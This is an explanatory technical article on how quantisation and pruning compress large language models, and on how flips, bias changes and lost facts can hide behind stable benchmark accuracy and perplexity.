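# How quantisation and pruning change the behaviour of large language models beyond benchmark accuracy

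## What do quantisation and pruning do to a language model?

A large language model is a program that computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Most of it consists of numbers called weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed. Quantisation and pruning make a trained model smaller. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, which limits it to a small set of possible values. Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes them. With either method, the compressed model computes only approximately what the original did.

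### Weights, activations and attention

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It passes these numbers through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and in every layer it multiplies them by matrices of weights. The numbers going into and coming out of each multiplication are called activations. Unlike the weights, the activations change with the text.

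Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. For each token the model computes three short lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and averages their values, counting the closest matches most. Each layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel. The second part, the feed-forward network, works on each token separately. After the last layer the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

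The software usually keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. Compressing that cache is a different technique from compressing the weights. It introduces its own errors and is not covered here.

### Why people compress models

OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes when each is stored in 16 bits, or two bytes. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) compares that figure with the 192 gigabytes of memory on Nvidia's B200, a data-centre processor. Smaller models run into the same memory limit on laptops and phones, where people want to run them for privacy and to save money (*Integer-Exact Microscaling*, 2026).

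The other reason to quantise a model is speed. To produce each token, the processor has to read the model's weights from memory, and *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) explains that this reading limits the speed of generation more than the arithmetic does. Storing each weight in fewer bytes therefore makes generation faster. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) stored OPT-175B, an open model from Meta, in 3 bits per weight, so that it fitted on one 80-gigabyte processor instead of five. On cheaper processors, the time per token fell from 589 to 130 milliseconds.

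W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. Most W4A16 software expands the weights back to 16 bits just before multiplying, so it reduces data movement but not arithmetic. This speeds up text generation much more than reading a long prompt, which involves far more arithmetic per byte. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, measured both on a server without a graphics processor, using Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A popular 4-bit format raised generation from 2.8 to 5.1 tokens per second but prompt reading only from 80 to 88, and in several 5-bit formats the model read prompts more slowly than the original did.

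### Rounding, groups and outliers

Four bits can represent 16 values. A common scheme uses the whole numbers from −8 to 7 and multiplies them by a shared number, called the scale or step. For example, if four weights are 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04, dividing the largest by 7 gives a step of 0.1. Dividing each weight by the step gives 7, −3.1, 1.2 and 0.4, which round to 7, −3, 1 and 0. The compressed model multiplies these by the step and uses 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0, each within half a step of the original weight.

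If we add a fifth weight of 7.0, the step has to grow to 1.0 for the scale to reach it. This outlier is represented exactly, but −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04 all round to zero, and 0.70 rounds to 1.0.

The usual remedy is to split each matrix into groups, also called blocks, of perhaps 32 to 128 weights and give each group its own step. An outlier then affects only the weights in its own group, but the extra steps take up storage. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) calculate in *QLoRA* that storing one 32-bit step for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight. They cut this to about 0.13 bits by quantising the steps as well.

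Activations have worse outliers than weights. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which a few activation features in models above roughly 6 billion weights were about 100 times larger than the rest, and setting those features to zero badly damaged the models' predictions. These outliers make it much harder to quantise both weights and activations to 4 bits (W4A4) successfully than to quantise only the weights to 4 bits and keep activations at 16 (W4A16).

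Jokar argues that better rounding cannot fix the problem, because the error depends on how far the largest value in a group exceeds a typical one. Most competitive 4-bit research methods therefore transform the numbers before rounding them. For example, a rotation turns the pair 7 and 1 into about 5.7 and 4.2, which are closer in size, so a single rounding step suits both much better. A matching rotation elsewhere in the layer keeps its output the same. Developers of large open models often have not used such transformations. Jokar found that the frontier releases of 2025 and 2026 that store 4-bit weights and use only part of the network for each token rounded weights in groups, kept sensitive matrices at higher precision and, in some cases, used quantisation-aware training, in which the model trains with the rounding already in place.

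### The main quantisation methods

The worked example used round-to-nearest, which considers only the weights and moves each one to the closest available value. This works well for most models at 8 bits, but at 3 bits it made OPT-175B unusable. Frantar and colleagues found that the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 8.3 to about 7,300.

GPTQ, the method they proposed instead, is designed to preserve a layer's outputs rather than its individual weights. It runs sample text through the model, records the inputs X that reach each layer, and looks for rounded weights Ŵ that make the squared difference ‖WX − ŴX‖² small. It rounds a layer's weights column by column, adjusting the remaining weights after each rounding to compensate for the error. Suppose the weights 0.04 and 0.12 always receive equal inputs, so together they multiply that input by 0.16. Round-to-nearest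 turns them into 0 and 0.1, which total 0.1. GPTQ rounds the first to 0, adds the missing 0.04 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.16 to 0.2, which is a little closer to the right total. GPTQ kept perplexity at 8.7 when it quantised OPT-175B to 3 bits.

AWQ (activation-aware weight quantisation) builds on the finding that a few weights matter far more than others. When Lin and colleagues rounded a 6.7-billion-weight OPT model to 3 bits, its perplexity rose from 10.9 to 23.5. Keeping 1 per cent of the weight channels in 16 bits reduced it to 11.4 if they chose the channels that receive the largest activations, but only to 22.4 if they chose the channels with the largest weights. Mixed precision is awkward for hardware, so AWQ instead multiplies the weights in the important channels by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor. For example, if the rounding step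 is 0.1, a weight of 0.04 normally rounds to zero. Doubling it gives 0.08, which rounds to 0.1, and halving the input makes its effect 0.05. Some weights don't gain (0.12 comes out as 0.1 either way), but doubling cuts the average error on these channels by nearly half if the group's largest weight, which sets the step, stays the same. Too large a factor enlarges the step and harms the other weights, so AWQ searches for the best factor for each layer.

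NF4, a 4-bit format from Dettmers and colleagues, uses unevenly spaced values. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve around zero, so evenly spaced values leave too many codes for the extremes, where there are few weights. NF4 divides each block of 64 weights by its largest absolute value, then rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 fixed levels between −1 and 1, which are closer together near zero. The levels come from the quantiles of a normal distribution, so that each should receive about the same number of weights. Dettmers and colleagues called the format information-theoretically optimal. *NF4 Isn't Information Theoretically Optimal (and that's Good)* (2023) disputes this because scaled weights cluster more tightly around zero in larger blocks, so no fixed set of levels is best for every block size. The software library bitsandbytes includes NF4 and an older 8-bit method, LLM.int8(),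 which keeps the few outlier dimensions in 16 bits.

FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format, in which the gaps between neighbouring values widen as the values get larger. In the version meant for weights and activations, one bit holds the sign, four hold the exponent and three hold the fraction, and the largest value is 448. The five weights of the example, including the outlier, become 7.0, 0.6875, −0.3125, 0.117 and 0.039, so none is rounded to zero. Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022), in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, stored the weights and activations of a 6.7-billion-weight GPT-3 model in 8 bits. Perplexity rose from 8.5 to 10.3 with evenly spaced integers but was 8.4 with FP8. Newer processors also support 4-bit floating-point formats, such as MXFP4 and NVFP4, which add a scale for each block of numbers.

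GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on ordinary computers, and it can hold weights in a dozen or more ways. In the oldest 4-bit type, Q4_0, each block of 32 weights has one step, as in the worked example. Q4_1 adds an offset for blocks whose values are not centred on zero. The later "K-quants", such as Q4_K_M, divide super-blocks of 256 weights into smaller groups and quantise the groups' steps too. The final letter stands for a small, medium or large variant. In Kurt's tests, Q4_K_M shrank Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 15.0 to about 4.6 gibibytes.

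In the early papers, the choice of quantisation method was decisive for OPT-175B at 3 bits, but it makes much less difference at 4 bits on a newer model. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) compares methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with only the weights quantised. With 4-bit integers, round-to-nearest kept 97.7 per cent of the original model's average benchmark score, and GPTQ kept 97.1 per cent. The number format made a larger difference, with round-to-nearest keeping 98.0 per cent in NVFP4 and 95.6 per cent in MXFP4.

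### Pruning

The simplest method is magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero. The share of weights set to zero is called the sparsity. On large language models, magnitude pruning fails at low sparsity. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) found that OPT-175B tolerated about 10 per cent sparsity with this method, and that at 50 per cent its perplexity rose from 8.35 to about 43,000.

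A weight's effect depends on the input it multiplies. A weight of 0.1 whose input has size 10 contributes 1.0 to the output, while a weight of 0.5 whose input has size 1 contributes 0.5. Magnitude pruning removes the first weight because it is smaller, even though this changes the output twice as much as removing the second would. Wanda, the method of Sun and colleagues, scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the size of its input, measured as the square root of the sum of the input's squared values over sample text. The first weight scores 1.0 and the second 0.5, so Wanda removes the second. It compares only weights that feed the same output, so every output loses the same share of its weights, and it leaves the remaining weights unchanged.

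SparseGPT removes some weights and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. Like GPTQ, it works through a layer column by column and tries to keep the layer's output the same, but it sets the chosen weights to zero instead of rounding them. If two weights, 0.04 and 0.12, always receive equal inputs, SparseGPT can set the first to zero and raise the second to 0.16 without changing the output. Real inputs rarely match this exactly, and a correction that fits the sample text may fit other text less well. Frantar and Alistarh removed half the weights of OPT-175B in about four hours on one processor, with no rise in perplexity.

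Smaller models lost more accuracy. Sun and colleagues report that at 50 per cent sparsity, the average score of Meta's LLaMA-7B on seven tasks fell from 60.0 per cent to 46.9 with magnitude pruning, 54.2 with Wanda and 54.9 with SparseGPT. LLaMA-65B's average fell from 67.0 to 66.7 with Wanda. All these models date from 2022 and 2023 and few people still use them, though Wanda and SparseGPT remain standard points of comparison.

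All three methods are forms of unstructured pruning, which zeroes individual weights anywhere in a matrix. The matrices keep their shape, and ordinary processors take as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme (2026), in *Prune, Update and Trim*, conclude that the savings in memory and time are therefore marginal, even with specialised software. The 2:4 pattern is a compromise that places two zeros in every four consecutive weights, an arrangement recent Nvidia processors can exploit. Pruning also saves less storage than the number of zeros suggests, because the file must record where the zeros are. A model with half its weights at zero and the rest in 4 bits needs an average of two bits per weight for the values and one for the positions, the same three bits as plain 3-bit quantisation. On OPT-175B the combination performed better,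 with a perplexity of 8.29 against 8.68 for GPTQ at 3 bits.

Structured pruning removes whole parts, so that what remains is a smaller model that any processor can run faster. Three targets are common:

- **Attention heads.** Removing a head deletes its share of the query, key and value matrices and the matching block of the matrix that combines the heads' outputs. In many recent models several query heads share one set of keys and values, and these have to go together.
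- **Columns and rows.** The feed-forward network passes through a long intermediate list of numbers. Dropping one entry deletes a column from the matrices that produce it and a row from the matrix that uses it, as *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out.
- **Layers.** A layer adds its result to its input, so without the layer the input passes on unchanged and the next layer can still read it.

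Removing weights in whole groups, such as columns or layers, is cruder than removing them individually, because a group usually contains some weights worth keeping. Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues removed half of Qwen3-14B, a 2025 model from Alibaba, by several methods and without retraining. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 8.6 to 18.2 with their own method, which removes heads and feed-forward columns and then adjusts the remaining feed-forward weights. With ShortGPT, which removes whole layers, it rose to about 1,300.

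### Calibration text and confidence calibration

GPTQ, AWQ, Wanda and SparseGPT all need sample text to measure activations, called calibration data in the literature and calibration text here. The software runs this text through the model and records what each layer receives, but does not train the model on it in the usual sense. The text contains no questions or answers. *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (Williams and Aletras, 2023) describes the usual practice of drawing 128 random passages of 2,048 tokens each, about 262,000 tokens in all, from web pages or from the kind of text used in training. Wanda can work with as few as eight passages. Round-to-nearest, NF4 and magnitude pruning use no calibration text. Researchers long assumed that any sample would work as well as another, but Williams and Aletras dispute this.

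Confidence calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. If a model answers 100 questions with 80 per cent confidence each and gets about 80 right, it is well calibrated. If it gets 60 right, it is overconfident. This is separate from calibration with sample text, although papers often call both simply "calibration". A method can use excellent calibration text and still produce a model with poor confidence calibration.

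### How researchers measure the damage

Perplexity comes from running a model over an existing text and noting the probability that it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ ).

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the average of −ln p is 1.386 and the perplexity is 4. Lower is better, and 1 is perfect. A model that split its probability evenly between four tokens at every step, giving each of these three 0.25, would also score 4, because perplexity depends only on the average. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) point out in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that losses on some tokens can cancel gains on others in this way.

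Multiple-choice scoring compares the probabilities that a model gives to listed answers, without letting it write. In MMLU, a large test of school and professional knowledge, the options carry the letters A to D and the letter with the highest probability counts as the answer. If those probabilities are 0.10, 0.55, 0.25 and 0.10, the answer is B, and it would count just the same at 0.95. Other tests, such as HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short scene, score the full text of each option. Longer options have lower probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so the software commonly divides by length:

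score of an option = (1/L) × Σ ln pⱼ,

where L is the option's length and pⱼ the probability of its j-th token. Suppose that one option has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and another has four tokens at 0.5 each. The first is likelier as a whole, at 0.10 against 0.06. Per token the second wins, with −0.69 against −1.15. (Some software counts characters instead of tokens.) Accuracy is then the share of questions on which the top-scoring option is the correct one.

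Researchers usually cite benchmark accuracy and perplexity as evidence that compression did not harm a model. The papers that introduced GPTQ, SparseGPT and Wanda all rely on both, and Dutta and colleagues describe benchmark accuracy as the predominant way to show that a compression method is sound. 4-bit formats do well by these measures. In Kurt's tests, the 4-bit format Q4_K_M lowered the average over five benchmarks from 69.5 to 69.2 and raised perplexity from 7.32 to 7.56.

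Perplexity and benchmark accuracy do not always agree. Three of Kurt's 5-bit formats had the same perplexity, 7.43, but scored 79.1, 78.5 and 75.7 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model scored 77.6 per cent. Kurt warns that small gains over the original may be noise, and the same caution applies to small losses. Neither measure compares the original and compressed models answer by answer, so the two can have equal accuracy and still get different questions right.

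KL divergence does compare them directly. At one position in a text, let P(x) be the original model's probability for token x and Q(x) the compressed model's. Then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose that just two tokens are possible, and that the original model gives them 0.8 and 0.2 and the compressed model 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. Both models still put the same token first, so a multiple-choice test would register no change. Researchers average the figure over many positions; Dutta and colleagues do so over every token of every answer option in a test. The calculation needs no correct answers, but it does need the original model, since what it measures is distance from that model and not quality.

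## How can answers change while accuracy stays the same?

If a compressed model gets 30 questions wrong that the original got right, and 30 right that the original got wrong, its benchmark score stays the same. Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft Research called each change of either kind a flip, and proposed reporting the share of flipped answers alongside accuracy for compressed models. They did not count questions where the two models gave different wrong answers. Including those would have raised their flip rates on MMLU by about two-fifths.

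### Flips in quantised and pruned models

Dutta and colleagues tested chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 and of Yi, a model family from the Chinese company 01.AI, on seven benchmarks. They applied six quantisation schemes, including SmoothQuant, which scales down outlier activations and scales up the matching weights to compensate, so that both fit into 8 bits. The table gives the change in MMLU accuracy, in percentage points, and the share of answers that flipped.

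| Scheme | Llama-2-7B: accuracy | Llama-2-7B: flips | Llama-2-70B: accuracy | Llama-2-70B: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8-bit weights | +0.08 | 0.6% | −0.01 | 0.3% |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | −0.30 | 4.2% | −0.55 | 3.3% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | −2.36 | 13.6% | −0.24 | 3.7% |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | −0.62 | 7.5% | −0.76 | 4.1% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | −0.58 | 8.3% | −0.45 | 4.3% |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −1.51 | 10.7% | −0.78 | 5.7% |

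Only GPTQ at 8 bits left the answers almost unchanged. The largest share of flipped answers, 13.6 per cent, came from a model that also lost 2.4 points of accuracy, so the change was visible in its accuracy score. Llama-2-13B is a clearer example because it lost only 0.14 points with GPTQ at 4 bits, while 6.5 per cent of its answers flipped.

Pruning had a similar effect. As Dutta and colleagues removed more of Llama-2-13B's weights with Wanda, its MMLU accuracy barely changed but flips rose steadily. They also removed the model's last layers, which earlier work had found possible without hurting benchmark scores. Flips rose almost linearly with the number of layers removed.

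In these tests the model only has to choose an option or predict a word, whereas on GSM8K it writes out several steps of working. Under the two bitsandbytes schemes, 12 to about 30 per cent of GSM8K answers flipped. The highest figure came from Cohere's Command R+ at 4 bits, where the change was also visible as a 19-point drop in accuracy. At 8 bits the same model's accuracy stayed at 69.522 per cent, although 12.4 per cent of its answers flipped. Only 2 to 5 per cent of answers flipped on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that was easier for the tested models.

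Few people still use these models, but a newer one shows the same pattern. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested a 27-billion-weight model that Cloudflare built for automated decisions, such as working out what a customer wants. They stored it in the 4-bit format Q4_K_M and asked it 31,275 questions. It got six fewer right than the original, a loss of 0.02 percentage points, but 436 answers had changed from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right.

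### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

If compression changed answers at random, we would expect more correct answers to become wrong than wrong answers to become correct. Most of these models get more questions right than wrong, so there are more correct answers to change. On a question with four options, any change to a correct answer makes it wrong, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it correct.

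Dutta and colleagues use the top margin, the difference in probability between a model's first and second choice, to explain why the numbers of correct answers gained and lost roughly balance. Compression shifts all the probabilities a little. If a model gives option A 0.80 and option B 0.12, moving 0.05 from A to B leaves A as the answer. If it gives them 0.41 and 0.37, the same shift makes B the answer. Models tend to have smaller margins when they are wrong. On MMLU, Llama-2-70B's top margin averaged 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. After 4-bit quantisation with bitsandbytes, 5.0 per cent of its right answers and 13.2 per cent of its wrong answers had changed.

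A wrong answer that changes also has a better chance of becoming right than the one in three expected from a random pick among the remaining options, because the model has often ranked the right option second. For Llama-2-70B, the published figures imply that about half of the changed wrong answers became right.

Suppose the original model gets 600 questions right and 400 wrong. Compression changes 6 per cent of the right answers, so 36 become wrong. It also changes 18 per cent of the wrong answers, which is 72, and half of those (36) become right. The compressed model therefore also scores 600, but 72 of the 1,000 answers, or 7.2 per cent, have flipped between right and wrong, and another 36 have changed from one wrong option to another.

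More generally, let a be the original model's accuracy, r the share of right answers that change, w the share of wrong answers that change, and s the share of those changed wrong answers that become right. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × w × s − a × r.

The gains and losses need not be equal. If the original model is 60 per cent accurate and half of the wrong answers that change become right, accuracy stays the same only when wrong answers change three times as often as right ones. At 90 per cent accuracy, wrong answers would have to change 18 times as often. Llama-2-70B would have kept the same accuracy if about 17 per cent of its wrong answers had changed. Only 13.2 per cent did, and its accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

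The explanation assumes that compression disturbs close decisions more or less at random, and later work supports this. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 19 open models, token by token, with 802 copies that had been quantised, pruned or otherwise disturbed. Where the two most likely tokens were close together, compression typically narrowed the gap between them in 50.4 per cent of cases and widened it in the rest, so it had no general tendency to push close decisions towards a change.

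Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, put the margin explanation into a formula and tested it on reward models. These give each answer a score, which developers use to train other models or to pick the best of several drafts. Let m be the difference between the scores that the original reward model gives two answers, and σ the typical error that quantisation adds to this difference. If the errors follow a bell curve,

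probability of a flip = Φ( −|m| / σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula gives 16 per cent when the difference equals σ, 2.3 per cent at twice σ and 0.1 per cent at three times σ. In all 30 combinations of reward model and quantisation method, at least 89 per cent of flips occurred where the difference was less than twice σ. The formula gets the order of the flips right better than their number. It predicted too many in every one of the 30 combinations, and too few in two of six tests with general language models acting as judges.

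When a model chooses between only two answers, every wrong decision that changes becomes right. One of the reward models, with a billion weights, made about 2,640 right decisions and 346 wrong ones before compression. After compression to NF4, a 4-bit format, it got 60 of the right ones wrong (2.3 per cent) and corrected 59 of the wrong ones (17 per cent), so its accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points. Losses and gains often cancel almost exactly like this, but not always. A smaller model in FP4, another 4-bit format, lost 265 right decisions and corrected 101 wrong ones, so its accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points.

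### The same cancellation in perplexity

Perplexity can hide changes in the same way because it is an average over tokens. Dutta and colleagues measured how much four quantisation schemes changed Llama-2-13B's log-probability for each token in a set of Wikipedia text. The differences were spread roughly evenly on both sides of zero.

Researchers added random noise to a model's log-probabilities to show how much its predictions could change while perplexity stayed the same. Perplexity was 5.70 at every noise level. The model's first choice matched the next token of the text 61.3 per cent of the time without noise, 58.2 per cent with noise of standard deviation 1, 42.5 per cent with 3 and 21.5 per cent with 5.

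The experiment exaggerates the problem. A model's probabilities must add up to 1, but noise this strong changes their sum unless the software rescales them, and rescaling would raise the perplexity. Severe compression does raise perplexity, as magnitude pruning did on OPT-175B. A small change in perplexity is therefore decent evidence that a model still works, but not that it makes the same predictions.

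### Do flips matter if accuracy holds?

Dutta and colleagues argue that most people use these models to write free text, and that multiple-choice accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model writes. They accept that when a task closely resembles the benchmark, such as answering exam questions, users may not care which questions the model gets right as long as the total is the same.

One test of compressed models used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in which the second part usually builds on the first answer. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored the answers out of ten. After compression, Llama-2-70B's score fell from 7.4 to between 6.8 and 7.2, depending on the scheme, and Yi-34B's fell from 7.4 to between 7.1 and 7.3. Scores fell more on the second part, where Llama-2-70B dropped from 7.35 to 6.39 with GPTQ at 4 bits.

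Dutta and colleagues also read Llama-2-70B's answers and judged those from the compressed versions clearly worse. The 4-bit version rambled more and often ignored instructions. For example, it didn't open a story with the sentence it was given, and it included books from 1954 when asked to list only those published after 1980.

The MT-Bench scores are weaker evidence than the flip counts. Llama-2-13B's score rose from 6.5 to 6.9 with SmoothQuant and to 6.8 with 4-bit bitsandbytes. Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains in the smaller models to noise in GPT-4's scoring, but noise of that size could also account for much of the larger models' losses. GPTQ at 8 bits flipped only 0.3 per cent of Llama-2-70B's MMLU answers, yet the model's MT-Bench score fell by 0.2 points. All six compressed versions of Llama-2-70B scored below the original, which is some evidence of a real loss, but one unusually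 high score for the original would produce the same pattern. The manual reading covered one model, and Dutta and colleagues call it subjective.

In a more recent experiment on the effects of flips, Shewale and colleagues had reward models pick the best of 64 solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. Across six quantised versions, the compressed model picked a different solution from the original on 15 to 66 per cent of problems, but the final answer differed on only 3 to 10 per cent because many of the solutions reached the same result. A user who wants only the final answer would notice little, but anyone who reads the working, or trains another model on it, would often get a different text.

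A more serious objection is that flips also happen without compression, as Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. Computers round the results of 16-bit arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the server handles together, so the same model can answer differently on two machines. They argue that flips are a sign of damage only when the correct answers lost outnumber those gained by more than chance would allow.

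Blagojevich and Sunderland measured this background by asking two of Cloudflare's models 2,400 questions and changing one thing at a time. Restarting the server, switching to other software or changing the batch size altered between 0 and 22 answers. Quantising to 8 bits altered 21 to 51, and quantising to 4 bits altered 84 to 139. These counts include changes from one wrong answer to another. The 4-bit changes clearly exceeded the background, but the mildest 8-bit format was hard to distinguish from it. The two models are closely related and ran on a single type of machine, so the background may be larger elsewhere.

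Flips at 4 bits are therefore real differences between the two models, but the number of flips alone does not show whether the compressed model is worse.

### From 8 bits down to 2

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, use a related measure, correctness agreement, which is the share of questions that both models get right. If both models score 60 per cent, correctness agreement can range from 20 per cent, when their correct answers overlap as little as possible, to 60 per cent, when they get the same questions right. The researchers quantised four models of 3 to 8 billion weights with llama.cpp, in formats from 8 bits to 2.

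Agreement changed little down to 4 bits and then fell. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the share of questions that both the original Llama-3.2-3B and its quantised version answered correctly was 57.3 per cent at 8 bits and at 4 bits (in the Q4_K format), 55.2 per cent at 3 bits and 50.2 per cent at 2 bits.

The highest agreement that Rababah and colleagues report is 68.2 per cent, for Mistral-7B at 6 bits on ARC. They conclude that the other 31.8 per cent of decisions flipped, but this is too high because it includes questions that both models got wrong. The 68.2 per cent covers only questions that both got right. The original model scored 80.8 per cent and the compressed model 71.0, so 12.6 per cent of answers went from right to wrong and 2.8 per cent from wrong to right, which makes a flip rate of 15.4 per cent.

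Accuracy also changed in that case. Llama-3.1-8B's results are even stranger, because its accuracy on ARC fell from 81.1 to 64.2 per cent at 8 bits and then fell no further down to 4 bits. Eight-bit rounding rarely does so much harm. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests, it changed about 1 or 2 per cent of answers. A more likely explanation is that the original and compressed models were tested under different conditions. If so, comparisons among the compressed versions are more reliable than comparisons with the original.

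The paper's best example of unchanged accuracy has a different weakness, in that the model scored little better than chance. Vicuna-7B scored 52 per cent on Winogrande both before and after 6-bit quantisation. Both versions were right on only 29.4 per cent of questions, so about 45 per cent of the answers had flipped. But Winogrande offers two options per question, and two unrelated guessers who each scored 52 per cent would both be right on 27 per cent of questions.

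Rababah and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that quantisation distorts most by comparing the spread of weights in each attention matrix before and after. At 3 bits, the matrices that produce queries and keys changed far more than those that produce values or combine the heads' outputs. Queries and keys determine which earlier tokens the model uses, so errors there could make it use the wrong ones.

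This is a plausible cause of flips, but the evidence is indirect. The paper measures distortion in the weights but does not test whether keeping queries and keys at higher precision would prevent flips. By one of its measures, KL divergence between the weight distributions, the query and key matrices were also less distorted at 2 bits than at 3, even though the models' answers were worse at 2 bits.

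### Bias scores that stay put

Averages other than accuracy can also hide changes. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, looked for this effect in tests of social bias. (The ICLR conference website has the paper under the title *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*.) They took ten models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, quantised each in five ways, and compared the 50 quantised models with the originals on 13 sets of questions.

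BBQ, one of these sets, describes two people and asks a question that the description does not answer, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The models gave that option almost no probability and divided the rest between the two people. The bias score depends on how often they pick the person who fits a stereotype. If quantisation moves as many picks towards the stereotype as away from it, the score stays the same. On BBQ and on a word-association test, 13 to 14 per cent of responses changed in cases where the overall score did not change significantly.

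The study's most quoted figure, 21 per cent, comes from FMT10K, a set of five-turn conversations. The replies are free text, so Hua and colleagues used another language model, Llama Guard 3, to classify them as biased or unbiased. They did not check its classifications by hand on this set. On three other sets, a graduate student labelled 400 responses without seeing the classifications. Where Llama Guard's classifications differed between the original model's reply and the compressed model's, the student's labels agreed in 64 per cent of cases. The true figure for FMT10K may therefore be well below 21 per cent. The results for BBQ and the word-association test do not have this problem, because the models chose from fixed options.

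The top-margin explanation fits these results too. Hua and colleagues measured how evenly a model spread its probability over the options. Where the spread was most even, 10 to 21 per cent of responses changed, depending on the set. Where the model strongly favoured one option, fewer than 2 per cent changed on most sets. When they trained models to be less certain before quantising them, more responses changed. This suggests that uncertainty is one cause of these changes, although the training may have altered other things.

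The studies disagree about the effect of model size. Dutta and colleagues generally found fewer flips in larger models, and Shewale and colleagues found the same in reward models. Hua and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from size, but they counted significant changes in overall bias scores rather than flips. About 11 per cent of those scores changed significantly, with rates of around 2 per cent for 8-bit weights and 9 to 13 per cent for the various 4-bit methods.

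Changes can also cancel out across groups of people. On the BBQ bias benchmark, biased responses about short people fell by 10.3 per cent across the quantised versions of Qwen2.5-14B, while those about men rose by 7 per cent. Averaged over all ten models, biased responses fell by 1.1 per cent for short people and rose by 1.6 per cent for men.

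## Does a compressed model forget facts before it loses other abilities?

Pruned models generally forget facts before they lose other abilities. In the main experiments, they began to lose facts once about 30 per cent of their weights were removed, but they could still use information in the prompt with half or more removed. Quantised models show no clear order. At 4 bits they usually lose few facts, and at 3 bits their reasoning seems to suffer about as much as their memory.

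### Recalling a fact and reading one

A model can get a fact from its weights, which store some of what it saw in training, or from the prompt. Most benchmarks mix the two. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) separated them with four kinds of task.

Closed-book questions come without a passage, so the model has to recall the answer. For example, it must name Bobby Vinton when asked who had a number one in the 1960s with "Roses Are Red". Open-book questions come with a passage that contains the answer, in this case an article about the song that names Vinton. The model can copy the answer, although it may already know it. To rule out recall, a third set of questions comes with passages that contradict the stored fact, and only the made-up answer in the passage counts as correct.

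In the fourth task, the model has to learn a function from examples. The prompt lists 32 rows of four whole numbers, each row with a label such as 1 or −1, and the model has to label a new row. A hidden rule, chosen at random each time, determines the labels, so the model cannot have learned the rule in training.

### Facts and prompts in pruned models

Jin and colleagues used SparseGPT to prune two OPT models and two LLaMA models, with 13 to 33 billion weights, in steps of 10 per cent. For each task they looked for the highest sparsity at which the four models' average accuracy stayed within a relative 5 per cent of the original, so an accuracy of 60 per cent could fall to 57.

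| Task | Test | Highest sparsity within 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book questions | TriviaQA | 30% |
| Closed-book questions | WebQuestions | 40% |
| Open-book questions | TriviaQA, with passages | 50% |
| Open-book questions | Natural Questions | 60% |
| Contradicting passages | DisentQA | 70% |
| Learning a function | Linear rule | 60% |
| Learning a function | Small neural network | 60% |
| Learning a function | Decision tree | 70% |

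The loss of facts barely showed in perplexity. At 30 per cent sparsity, LLaMA-13B's perplexity on web text had risen only from 6.6 to 6.8.

The order was the same with other methods and models, but the gaps were smaller. With Wanda, the limits were 30 per cent for closed-book TriviaQA, 40 per cent for open-book TriviaQA and 50 per cent for the linear rule. For two versions of Pythia-12B, another open model, the limits were 20, 30 and 50 per cent.

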